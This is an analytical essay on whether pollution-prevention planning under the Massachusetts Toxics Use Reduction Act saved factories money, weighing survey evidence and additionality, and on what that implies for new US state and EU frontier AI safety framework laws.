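# Cost savings found through pollution prevention planning, and whether frontier AI safety planning can repeat them

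## What planning laws ask of factories and of AI developers

A planning mandate is a law that makes a firm study the risks it poses to others and write a plan for reducing them, while leaving the choice of measures largely to the firm. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 (TURA) is a planning mandate for factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals. Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed planning laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law makes the largest of these companies write a safety framework, a plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models.

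TURA requires a factory to write a plan but not to carry it out. The law's designers expected that a factory made to look closely at its own chemical use would find practical, affordable ways to use less, some of which would save it money. They expected the factory to adopt these changes voluntarily.

According to the Massachusetts TURA program's *TUR Planning and TUR Planners* (2021), planning was also a political compromise, which industry representatives and environmental and health advocates agreed on in place of bans or restrictions on particular chemicals. The program, which is assessing its own work, believes that experience has proved the designers right.

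The same reasoning applies less well to AI. Many AI safety measures require the developer to give up computing power, speed or capability. This loss is usually called the safety tax, or the alignment tax when it comes from how the developer trains a model. If a plan identifies only measures that carry such a loss, the developer has no selfish reason to act on it.

### How a planning mandate differs from other rules

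A regulator who wants less solvent in the air around a factory can name the equipment the factory must install, or set a limit on emissions and let the factory work out how to stay under it. Both approaches require a lot of knowledge in advance. To name the equipment, the regulator has to know what works in which plant, and to set a limit, the regulator has to know what level is safe and attainable and be able to measure emissions.

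A planning mandate moves much of that work to the firm, which knows its own processes best. Such mandates are a form of what scholars call management-based regulation, which requires planning and internal management instead of set technologies or results. *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), by Cary Coglianese and Colton Crum, describes the usual form. The firm must draw up a plan to identify and monitor its risks, produce and implement protective procedures, and document what it changes, sometimes under an auditor's oversight. TURA is among the lighter of these rules because it makes planning compulsory but not implementation.

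### What a Massachusetts plan contains

Section 11 of the act, the Massachusetts General Court's *Toxics use reduction plans*, sets out what a plan must contain. A plan opens with the factory's management policy on toxics and a description of the plan's scope and objectives. It then covers each production unit separately, meaning each process that makes or uses a listed chemical.

For each unit, the firm must record which listed chemicals the unit uses and in what amounts, and analyse current and projected use, emissions and byproduct (roughly, the waste that leaves a process before any treatment). It must then make a "comprehensive economic and technical evaluation" of the technologies, procedures and training programs that might reduce its use of each chemical. The plan must give the expected cost, expected savings and schedule for each measure the firm decides to adopt.

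Section 11 does not separately require firms to calculate the full present cost of each toxic chemical. In practice, though, a firm can hardly estimate what it would save by using less of a solvent without working out what the solvent costs now, including handling and disposal. Firms therefore do this calculation, or should, before a manager decides whether an option is worthwhile.

A toxics use reduction planner must then certify that the plan meets the state environment department's criteria. Planners need seven years of relevant work experience, though a degree can replace part of this. The standard route to certification also includes a 40-hour course and a state exam, and planners must keep up their training afterwards. According to the TURA program, in 2021 there were 115 planners qualified to work for any company and 63 active planners who could work only for their own employer. The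 planner certifies only the quality of the plan, so the certificate is not evidence that anyone has acted on it.

The factory must also tell all its employees about the plan six months before it is due and invite suggestions. It keeps the full plan on the premises, where the department can ask to see it, and files only a summary with the state. The first update is due after two years, and the department sets the timetable after that. Section 11 does not require the factory to do what its plan describes, although the plan must include a schedule for doing it.

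### Which measures a firm will take up unasked

A small invented example shows how far this design can reach. Suppose a factory that cleans metal parts with solvent spends $10,000 of staff time studying the process. That is its search cost, the price of finding out whether a worthwhile measure exists. The study turns up two possible changes, with these yearly figures:

| Measure | Cost to the factory | Savings to the factory | Private return | External benefit |
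|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lid on the cleaning tank | $5,000 | $25,000 | +$20,000 | $30,000 |
| Switch to a water-based cleaner | $60,000 | $40,000 | −$20,000 | $50,000 |

The private return is what a measure brings the firm minus what it costs the firm. The external benefit is the harm that people outside the firm avoid and for which nobody pays the firm. Society gains from either measure, by $50,000 for the lid and $30,000 for the cleaner, but a factory that is free to choose will adopt only the lid. If a measure saves the firm S, costs it C and spares outsiders harm worth E, the firm acts when S − C is above zero, while the public gains whenever S − C + E is above zero. A plan that nobody has to carry out does nothing for measures that meet only the second condition, unless outside pressure changes the firm's costs or savings.

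The lid is a win-win discovery, meaning a measure found through planning that reduces harm to others and leaves the firm better off after all its costs. Even in the first year, the factory is $10,000 ahead after paying for the study. If the study had cost $25,000, the factory would have ended that year $5,000 behind, but it would still have fitted the lid because the law had already made it spend the money on the study. A planning mandate can therefore cut pollution through measures that save more than they cost, but not enough to cover the study that found them. Any claim that planning saved firms money has to account for the cost of the study.

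Additionality is the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the law. Suppose ten such factories write plans and all ten fit lids, but four had already ordered theirs. The law led to only six of the lids, which avoid $180,000 of harm a year. Counting all ten would give $300,000.

### What frontier developers must write and do

California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws that has taken effect. It came into force on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from developers who break it (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). Its main duties apply only to large frontier developers, of which there are very few. The bill defines these as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue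 above $500 million in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The law also covers only very large harms. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

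California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics. These include how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights. Anyone who copies these weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. The developer must review the framework every year and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

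SB 53 is close to the reverse of TURA. A Massachusetts factory must work out what its options would cost and save, but it need not adopt any of them. SB 53 makes a Californian developer follow through on the commitments in its framework, though none of the ten topics the framework must cover concerns money. A developer can promise to run a safety classifier, a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones, without ever recording what the classifier costs or whether a cheaper one would work as well. Developers may well make these calculations privately, but SB 53 gives them no incentive to do so.

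The duty to comply could also make plans more timid. A factory need not carry out its plan, so it risks little by studying an ambitious option. A developer can be penalized for breaking a promise it has published, so it has some reason to promise only what it already does. It can weaken its framework later, provided it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a federal minimum standard for frameworks, with government examiners to check both the framework and the developer's compliance.

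New York has amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to make it much like California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The change addressed Hochul's complaint that the original bill put broad obligations on developers "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

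Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Unlike the other two states' laws, it will require developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this requirement as the first of its kind in any state. Such an audit would check whether the firm did what it had undertaken to do, which a Massachusetts planner's certificate does not cover. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation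 and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

The European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, in broad terms, to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, which includes a chapter on safety and security, spells out these duties for companies that sign it. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares that chapter with the American state laws and several other texts. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's, and the EU's AI Office can also designate smaller models. Signatories must also consider harms to society such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The code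 also calls for outside evaluation, but developers can skip it if their model resembles one already accepted as safe or if they cannot find qualified evaluators.

CSIS found four obligations in all nine of the texts it compared. Developers must put a safety framework into practice, publish it (often with redactions), assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them. None of the four requires developers to estimate what each measure would cost or save them.

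The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of pledges with no statute behind it, signed by six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Its full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that "super intelligence" is only President Trump's preferred term for AI. The signatories promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior, staff with the power to act on what they find, outside assessment, and review by an independent committee of the board. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it.

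The accord had no dates until 3 December 2026, when the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee that will review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

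| Text | Who it covers | Status in December 2026 | Must the firm follow its own plan? | Must it cost its options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TURA, section 11 | Massachusetts factories using large quantities of listed toxics | In force, first plans due in 1994 | No | Yes, with expected savings |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | Yes | No |
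| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Takes effect January 2027 | Yes | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Takes effect January 2027, framework and audit duties a year later | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | No |
| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories with models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the AI Office designates | Voluntary | Yes, once signed | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Voluntary, first deadlines 31 December 2026 | No legal duty | No |

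Additionality is a harder problem for the AI laws than the table suggests. When the California legislature passed SB 53, it found that the major developers were already writing, using and publishing frameworks voluntarily. It said it was acting because not all developers were reporting consistently and fully enough to protect the public. CSIS observes that the state bills that became law were the modest ones, close to what the industry was already doing. A firm that has never planned is likely to learn the most from a duty to plan. This fits a survey for the TURA program's 2008–09 assessment, in which 70% of respondents always or usually found new options in their first planning cycle, but only 4% usually did so after the second.

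A planning law could still change what some AI developers do. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A mandate could push the other four to do this testing, but it is unclear whether they would find problems that would save them money to fix.

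### The case for regulating AI through planning

Coglianese and Crum recommend management-based regulation for AI in general, not only for frontier developers. They point out that AI systems do jobs as different as recommending films, screening for cancer and driving cars, that they differ in design and training data, and that they keep changing after release. A regulator who wrote fixed rules for all of them would be guessing, and would know less about each system than the firm that built it. Coglianese and Crum would have regulators require firms to document what a system is for and how it might fail, and to monitor it in use. Regulators could also require adversarial testing, outside audits or, for the riskier systems, official approval of the firm's plan. Fixed rules would remain for the few dangers that a regulator can specify in advance. For example, a rule could set out how a chatbot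 should respond to someone who asks for instructions for self-harm.

None of that depends on safety being profitable, but the evidence that such rules work may. Coglianese and Crum cite two studies to show that management-based regulation has reduced risk in other fields. A 2007 study by Bennear found less toxic pollution in states with prevention planning laws, and a 2017 study by Minor and Parrett found less foodborne illness after food safety planning became compulsory. Coglianese and Crum add that good results are "never guaranteed".

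How far the toxics evidence applies to AI depends on why the factories acted. If planning showed them savings they had overlooked, a similar law will change what AI developers do only where a safety measure is profitable and they have not yet noticed. If the factories were mainly responding to public scrutiny or the prospect of stricter rules, a planning law might work on AI developers even where safety costs them money, provided they face the same pressure. SB 53 also includes a duty to comply, which TURA lacked. This duty can hold a developer to an unprofitable promise, but only if the developer has made one.

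## Massachusetts: what factories saved and how it was measured

Most of the evidence that planning saved Massachusetts factories money comes from the agencies that run the TURA program, or from consultants they hired. The Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI), at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, trains planners and commissions evaluations of the program. The Office of Technical Assistance (OTA) sends engineers to factories that ask for free, confidential advice. Yearly fees from the factories help fund both agencies, which therefore have an interest in showing that factories get their money back. The agencies' figures are still useful, partly because the main study includes enough of its survey results for readers to check them.

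### One factory: Acushnet Rubber

Acushnet Rubber, later renamed Precix, employed about 900 people in New Bedford making wiper blades, seals and brake parts. The Massachusetts Office of Technical Assistance's 1997 *OTA Case Study* of the company puts its savings at almost $2 million a year from cutting its use of several toxic chemicals, water and energy.

One of the chemicals was trichloroethylene (TCE), a suspected carcinogen that Acushnet used to clean grease off metal parts. *The Roles of Materials and Cost Accounting in an Environmental Management System* (Bailey and Thomas, 2003) reports that the company tracked its TCE and found that 19,000 of the 47,000 pounds it used in 1995, or 40%, escaped into the air. Bailey was the company's environmental director and a toxics use reduction planner. OTA reports that use fell from 40,000 pounds in 1989 to under 10,000 in 1996, which is hard to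 reconcile with Bailey's figure.

The two accounts agree about the money. The solvent cost $20,000 a year, but giving it up saved $100,000. The rest of the saving came from $50,000 of labor, $14,000 of energy and about $16,000 of other costs, such as tracking the chemical and training people to handle it. A manager who looked only at the solvent bill would have seen a fifth of the saving.

To get that saving, Acushnet spent a year and a half persuading its suppliers to replace the grease they used when stamping the parts with a light oil that evaporates. The oil worked for the flat parts, which made up about 80% of Acushnet's purchases. Acushnet cleaned the cylindrical parts with a water-based product and stopped using TCE in December 1996.

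Acushnet also saved on permit fees. Factories have usually booked these fees as general overhead, which hides the processes that cause them, but Acushnet assigned them to the processes responsible. After cutting its emissions, it moved to a cheaper class of air permit, which saved $23,000 of a $26,000 yearly bill. Bailey and Thomas think the company might have missed this saving if it had left the fees in overhead.

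| Change at Acushnet | When | Yearly saving | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recirculating water | By 1997 | Over $1,750,000 | Water conservation program |
| Efficient lights and motors | From 1992 or earlier | $124,000 | "Green Lights" energy program |
| Ending TCE | 1995–96 | $100,000 | Disposal costs and health risk |
| Replacing methylene chloride, another solvent | 1992 | $60,000 | Health risk, air rules and TURA reporting |
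| Dipping parts in adhesive instead of spraying | By 1996 | $40,000 | Workers' suggestion |
| Cheaper permit and waste status | About 1996 | $27,000 | Cost accounting |
| Zinc oxide dispenser | 1994 | At least $7,750 | Waste and spills in handling |
| New mold release agent | 1990–95 | None reported | Labeling rule for ozone-depleting chemicals |

Nearly 90% of the "almost $2 million" comes from lower water and sewer charges. The company cut its water use from 400 million gallons a year to 25 million, mainly by recirculating cooling and process water. But TURA plans in the 1990s covered toxic chemicals, not water, and OTA does not trace the water program to the toxics plan. Ending TCE use accounts for about 5% of the total.

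It is also hard to tell how much of the remaining savings came from the law. Acushnet replaced methylene chloride two years before its first plan was due. It ended TCE while seeking certification under ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that many large manufacturers require of their suppliers. OTA reports that the toxics plan gave the company a head start on certification because much of the tracking was already in place. According to CommonWealth Beacon, a Massachusetts news outlet, Acushnet had committed to environmental planning before the law passed. Bailey still credited the law, saying it "took us to the next level."

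Setting up the ISO system cost Acushnet $250,000, much more than an ordinary toxics plan. Bailey and Thomas calculate that it paid for itself in 8.4 months, but they overstate the savings in two ways. They count $100,000 of safety training as a yearly saving, although their text describes it as the price of training that the company combined with its ISO training. They also raise the $60,000 saving from methylene chloride to $87,846 by compounding it at 10% a year, well above inflation at the time. Without those two steps, the system saved $227,000 a year and paid for itself in about 13 months. Few investments do as well, so Acushnet is good evidence that a factory can overlook profitable changes, though weaker evidence that a planning mandate reveals them.

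### The 1997 benefit-cost study

TURI hired Abt Associates, a consulting firm, to estimate the law's costs and savings across the state. *Benefit-Cost Analysis of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act* (Currier and Van Atten, 1997) reports the results. Abt contacted all 645 factories that had filed chemical-use reports in 1993 and interviewed 434 by telephone. Of those, 420 agreed to a second survey about costs, sent by fax, and 215 returned it. The statewide estimates are therefore based on answers from a third of the factories, and fewer for some questions.

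Factories answering the fax survey reported the change in their yearly operating costs due to all projects they had carried out "as a result of TURA activities". They entered each change in the year it first occurred. Currier and Van Atten assumed that each change lasted through 1997, and multiplied the average change by the number of factories in the program each year. The factories forecast the figures for 1996 and 1997.

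They treated equipment separately, spreading its price over 15 years at 7% interest, so a $91,000 machine counts as a cost of about $10,000 a year. They then converted every amount to its 1995 value by multiplying it by 1.07^(1995 − year), so a dollar saved in 1990 counts as $1.40 and a dollar saved in 1997 as 87 cents.

| 1990–97, in millions of 1995 dollars | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reporting chemical use | 9.9 |
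| Writing and updating plans | 10.1 |
| Fees to the state | 29.1 |
| Planner training and certification | 0.3 |
| Equipment | 27.1 |
| **Total costs** | **76.6** |
| Lower operating costs | 88.2 |
| Federal grants | 2.3 |
| **Total benefits** | **90.5** |

Writing plans was a small part of the cost. The average factory spent $9,782 on its first plan, which covered roughly 125 hours of staff time and some consulting, and $5,714 on an update. Factories paid nearly three times as much in state fees as they spent on all their planning.

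For Massachusetts as a whole, the benefits exceed the costs by about $14 million, but the factories did less well. Currier and Van Atten did not count as costs about $5.0 million in fees that the factories paid and the legislature diverted to unrelated programs. The benefits also include grants, about half of which went to three companies and the rest to the agencies and their partners. With all the fees counted and the grants left out, the factories saved $88.2 million and spent $81.6 million. Their gain of $6.6 million is roughly $1,300 per factory per year, and it would disappear if the savings were 8% lower.

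Currier and Van Atten also put no value on some benefits of planning, including better products and better health for workers and neighbors, which was the law's main purpose. But health gains are mostly external benefits, so they do not affect whether planning was profitable for the factories.

The results behind the average also varied widely between factories. Only 40% of respondents reported any change in operating costs. Of these, 64% reported savings, 28% increases and 8% a mix of the two. So about 55 of the 215 factories, or roughly a quarter, reported a clear saving, and about 24 reported a clear increase.

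Abt also asked which kinds of cost had gone up or down, and about 200 factories answered:

| Type of cost | Factories reporting a decrease | Factories reporting an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 81 | 22 |
| Waste disposal | 65 | 19 |
| Water | 41 | 12 |
| Energy | 16 | 25 |
| Labor | 22 | 79 |
| Permits, safety training and other compliance | 31 | 83 |
| Insurance | 6 | 1 |

Factories tended to save on materials and waste and to spend more on labor and paperwork. More factories reported a change in these costs than the 40% (86 of 215), since compliance costs alone changed at 114. Presumably many factories knew a cost had changed but could not put a net dollar figure on it.

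A few large answers strongly affect the average. For 1997, 87 factories gave a figure, and their average saving was $19,228. One factory reported $800,000, almost half the combined total, and without it the average would be $10,149. These figures come from the raw answers, before Currier and Van Atten carried earlier savings forward, so the effect on their final estimate is uncertain. But they multiplied an average by the number of factories in the state, which also scaled up the unusual answers.

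Non-response could also have biased the results. Currier and Van Atten compared the factories that answered with those that did not, and found almost no difference in how much toxic chemical they used or in whether they also reported to the federal toxics inventory. They concluded that any bias was negligible. But this comparison cannot show whether factories with savings to report were more likely to return the form, the bias that would matter most here.

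### How much of the saving came from planning

The timing of the savings casts doubt on the idea that planning produced them. Factories did not have to finish a plan until July 1994. But Currier and Van Atten estimated $79.8 million in yearly savings before conversion to 1995 values, and $37.0 million of that falls in 1990 to 1993. Converting to 1995 values gives the early years more weight and raises their share from 46% to 53%. The estimate includes $6.0 million for 1990, although factories did not file their first chemical-use reports until July 1991.

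Some of the later savings also came from changes made before the plans. Currier and Van Atten assumed that each change lasted through 1997, so a factory that switched solvents in 1991 would still be saving money from the switch in 1997. The average factory was saving $14,300 a year in 1993 and expected to save $22,300 in 1997. Under that assumption, changes made from 1994 onward would explain the $8,000 difference, a little over a third of the 1997 figure. This estimate is rough, because a factory preparing its first plan might have acted on it in 1993.

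Factories knew from 1989 that they would have to report and plan, which could account for part of the early savings. A factory that eliminated a chemical before its plan was due did not have to write a plan for it and stopped paying a yearly fee of $1,100 for that chemical. A factory acting for these reasons was responding to the law, but it may have been avoiding a burden more than discovering a saving. Industry also had a political reason to show results. CommonWealth Beacon reports that business groups accepted the law in 1989 under threat of a ballot question that would have imposed much more sweeping rules.

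OTA's free advice is another plausible cause, since OTA began work in 1990. In *The Effect of Providing On-site Technical Assistance for Toxics Use Reduction*, Reibstein (2006) compared 443 companies that OTA had visited with 612 that it had not, using data for 1993 to 2002. After adjusting for changes in production, he found that visited companies reduced their toxics use by an average of 9.4% more after the visit than before it. They also did better than companies that OTA had not yet visited but later would, which is a useful comparison because both groups eventually asked for help.

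Reibstein's study does not fully account for self-selection, because a company may ask for a visit just when it is ready to change something. Many asked after inspectors had found them breaking a rule. Reibstein worked for OTA, but researchers at Boston University also analyzed the data and reached a similar conclusion. His study measures pounds of chemicals, not dollars, but it suggests that some of the apparent effect of planning came from engineers' visits. CommonWealth Beacon found that even the law's critics in industry praised OTA's help.

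Factories also had other reasons to cut pollution at the time. The federal government had published data on their toxic releases since the late 1980s and was asking companies to cut 17 priority chemicals voluntarily. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, was phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and waste disposal was becoming more expensive.

Three of the Massachusetts Office of Technical Assistance's own success stories show these pressures. *1,1,1 Trichloroethane Elimination At Hardigg Industries* describes a company that dropped a solvent because of its customers, its employees and a federal labeling rule. *Materials Management Yields Major Savings For Anitec* describes an effort that a printing-plate maker began in 1984, five years before the law. *Lightolier Elimination of Trichloroethylene and Reduction of VOC Emissions* (1997) reports more than $2 million in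 savings at a lighting factory that had been cutting toxics since the late 1980s to meet corporate goals, with help from state workshops.

Currier and Van Atten declined to estimate TURA's health benefits, partly because they could not separate the law's effect on chemical exposure from the effects of other factors. They nevertheless credited the law with every reported dollar of savings, because Abt had asked about changes resulting from TURA.

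Currier and Van Atten also subtracted the planning costs that factories would have incurred without the law, but made no such adjustment to savings. Abt had asked factories what share of their planning costs fell into this group, and the average answer was 21%. Currier and Van Atten had no equivalent figure for savings. The share of savings that would have happened anyway is unknown but unlikely to be zero. If it was also 21%, the $88.2 million in savings falls to about $70 million, which is less than the costs.

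Planning probably helped. In Abt's telephone survey, 89% of respondents said planning had contributed to their reductions in toxics, and 70% said they had identified opportunities while preparing their 1994 plan. The evidence supports the claim that most factories found options by planning, but it is much weaker for the claim that those options account for most of the savings.

### Why 67% and one quarter can both be right

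The program's publications include a much higher figure than one quarter. Massey (2011), in *Program assessment at the 20 year mark*, writes that 67% of respondents in the 1997 evaluation cited cost savings as a benefit of their toxics projects. The program's agencies ran that evaluation themselves, drawing on three studies by contractors, according to *Evaluating Progress* (1997) by the Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI). The 67% probably comes from Abt's telephone survey, published separately by TURI as *Survey Evaluation of the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Program* (1997).

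The two figures measure different things. A factory can truthfully cite cost savings as a benefit if it saves on anything at all. If it spent $20,000 less on solvent each year but $25,000 more on labor, it would count toward the 67%, but in the fax survey it would have reported a $5,000 increase in costs. In that survey, 81 factories were spending less on chemicals, but only about 55 reported a clear saving overall.

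The two figures may also cover different groups. The 67% concerns the benefits of carrying out projects, so it may leave out factories with no projects, whereas the quarter is a share of all factories that returned the fax. The fax survey also required a dollar estimate and told factories to write "N.A." if they could not make one, so some factories with real savings will not have reported them.

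The one-quarter figure is the better guide to private return because it is closer to what a factory gained after its running costs. It may omit some factories that saved money but could not say how much. It also includes some that had not recovered what they spent on equipment, because the question about operating costs did not cover that spending.

### Fewer discoveries with each plan

Abt surveyed the program again for TURI in 2008, sending an online questionnaire to all 561 factories that had filed reports for 2006. It received 196 replies. Massey, who worked at TURI, reports that 41% cited financial savings from projects carried out since 2000. More cited increased management attention to environmental practices (55%) and better worker health and safety (51%).

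Cost was also a barrier for 55% of respondents, second only to technical problems at 62%. Massey points out that this does not conflict with the 41%, since a factory can profit from one project and reject another as too expensive. Concerns about product quality stopped projects at 49% of factories, and customers' requirements did so at 45%. One factory that coats metal with zinc tried a purer grade containing less lead, but the coating was so poor that managers went back to the old grade. Another could not replace cadmium because its customers in the Defense Department specified it for airplane and parachute parts.

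Massey reads the fall from 67% to 41% as a sign that factories had used up their easiest options early. That is plausible, but the two surveys may not have asked the question in the same way. Many respondents in 2008 also did not know what their factory had spent or saved more than a year earlier, and Massey warns against firm conclusions about spending and savings over time.

The answers about planning itself are better evidence of decline. 70% of respondents always or usually found new options in a first plan, but only 4% usually did so after the second, though nearly all said they sometimes found something useful in later plans. The 70% matches the share who told Abt in the 1990s that their 1994 plan had identified opportunities.

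Robert Ruddock of Associated Industries of Massachusetts, the state's main business lobby, told CommonWealth Beacon around 2000 that after the first plan "there is little value in the updates". His group had an interest in this view because it wanted a voluntary program instead, but TURI's own survey later largely supported him. Polaroid paid $85,250 in fees for its five factories in 1998 and estimated that the total cost, including staff time, was about twice that. State officials responded by citing the net savings from the Abt study, but that figure is an average over eight years and cannot show that a factory's third plan was worth writing.

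One of the clearest examples of a late discovery in Massey's study is from 2007. A factory that had been in the program since 1990 was buying a caustic solution in 30-gallon drums, and workers had to handle at least 2,500 of them a year. At the workers' suggestion, the factory installed a bulk tank and automated the process, which saved $70,000 a year on raw materials and ended the drum handling. Factories had to invite such suggestions for every plan, but this one adopted an idea that looks simple in hindsight only 13 years after the first planning deadline.

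New technology can also make an old plan worth revisiting. Some factories could not switch from solvents to water-based cleaning in the mid-1990s. By the end of the decade, they could buy sealed degreasing machines that lose far less solvent. One metal products factory bought such machines in 2001 and cut its use of the solvent TCE from more than 10 tons a year to less than one.

Campbell and Levenstein interviewed toxics planners for a 2001 article, *Low-hanging fruit*, which made a more basic criticism. According to Massey's summary, they found that some planners led real change in their factories, while others resisted it and did not promote true toxics use reduction. The effort companies put into planning varied widely, and the state had set no clear standard for a good plan. On this view, factories took the easy, profitable options and left the rest because the law let them decide how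 thoroughly to search for others.

Massey largely accepts that factories picked the easy options first, but replies that the program is meant to work this way. Factories choose what makes business sense, and the agencies then try to make more options affordable through research, grants and advice. Amendments in 2006 also let factories plan for savings in water, energy or materials in some cycles instead of repeating the toxics plan. Reibstein (2011), in *The experiences of four corporate officials managing compliance*, argues that the law saves money and cuts pollution. The evidence comes from four company officials who spoke at a symposium for the law's 20th anniversary, and speakers at such an event are unlikely to be typical.

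Neither reply removes the limit that Campbell and Levenstein identified. If factories can afford the harder options only with grants and free engineering, the duty to plan was not enough to make factories adopt them.

### The record since 2009

The Toxics Use Reduction Institute (TURI) has not repeated its survey of savings. Its *Program Assessments* lists the 2009 assessment, which Massey's article draws on, as the most recent. Since then the agencies have mostly published case studies. Massey and Jacobs (2017) collected a number of these in *Toxics Use Reduction and Resource Conservation* and interviewed companies for updates.

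The latest collection, *Enhancing Competitiveness through Toxics Use Reduction* (Hannahan, Tenney and Hudson, April 2026), was written for TURI and argues for more funding. It notes that the program's fees have not changed since 1989 and that TURI's grant budget has fallen 84% since 2000 after inflation. Its main table lists seven companies that each save between $8,750 and $57,000 a year. TURI chose these companies as successes, so they don't show how often a plan saves money.

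The remaining projects do appear to take longer to pay off. Boyd, which makes components for medical devices and semiconductors, worked with TURI for six years to replace a carcinogenic cleaning chemical. It invested $270,000 and now saves $31,000 a year, so the change will take almost nine years to pay for itself, not counting any grant. Across TURI's work on a class of solvents from 2017 to 2025, companies invested $1.4 million and save $270,000 a year, a payback period of about five years. By comparison, Acushnet's replacement for methylene chloride paid for itself within six months in 1992. Some recent projects still pay off quickly. Three dry cleaners that switched to water-based cleaning with TURI's support recovered their money in between four months and just over three years.

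Many of the recent companies had a second reason to act, because federal rules now ban or restrict several of these solvents. Boyd's new process spared it the cost of complying with those rules. That saving is a real private return, but it comes from binding regulation, and a planning mandate alone would not have produced it.

One of the larger recent savings in the 2026 report comes from resource planning under the 2006 amendments. Riverdale Mills, which makes wire mesh, found ways to use less electricity and water with the help of a TURI grant and technical support, and now saves $278,762 a year. Acushnet's largest savings also came from utilities.

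Two of the main figures in Hannahan and colleagues' report need caution. The report states that operating costs fell by 50% within seven years of the law's adoption, citing the 1997 evaluation. The benefit-cost study done for that evaluation found no such drop. Of its respondents, 60% reported no change in operating costs, and the highest average saving was about $22,000 per factory. The report also gives yearly savings of $4.5 million for 2000 to 2006, from the survey whose financial answers Massey thought too patchy for firm conclusions. If that figure is roughly right, yearly savings were well under half of the $11.9 million that Currier and Van Atten projected for 1997.

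Massachusetts has more complete data on chemicals than on money, because factories must report their chemical use every year. Hannahan and colleagues draw on the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection's release for 2023, which tracks a core group of factories and chemicals that the law has covered since 2000. Production in this group rose by 51% between 2000 and 2023. Adjusted for production, its use of toxic chemicals fell by 67% and its waste by 73%.

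The adjustment makes a large difference. Reibstein found that total reported use across the program barely changed, from 1.22 billion pounds in 1990 to 1.2 billion in 2003, although most companies had increased production and the state had added new chemicals to the list. Factories were making more with each pound of chemical. Planning should encourage that efficiency, but so would federal bans, better equipment and higher disposal costs, which also affected factories in states without a planning law.

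## Other states and Ontario: whether the gains appeared elsewhere

Massachusetts publishes yearly figures on how much its factories have cut their toxic waste and releases, but these figures alone cannot show what the factories would have done without the law. Nash (2012), in *The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act*, pointed out that the state's environment department had not checked whether factories in other states made similar cuts. If they did, something other than planning may explain the cuts in Massachusetts.

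Several researchers have made comparisons of this kind across the country. They rely on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) database in which manufacturers report each year how much of each listed chemical they release to air, water and land. The inventory does not record what a plant spent or saved, so researchers can use it to test whether planning laws reduced pollution, but not whether they saved plants money.

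### Fourteen states with planning laws

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied 14 states that adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Bennear used plants in states without such rules to estimate what would have happened anyway.

Suppose the average plant in a state with a planning law cut its yearly releases from 200,000 pounds to 120,000 after the law took effect, while the average plant in states without one went from 200,000 to 150,000. The average plant cut 50,000 pounds without a planning law, so only 30,000 of the 80,000-pound cut counts as the law's effect, or additionality.

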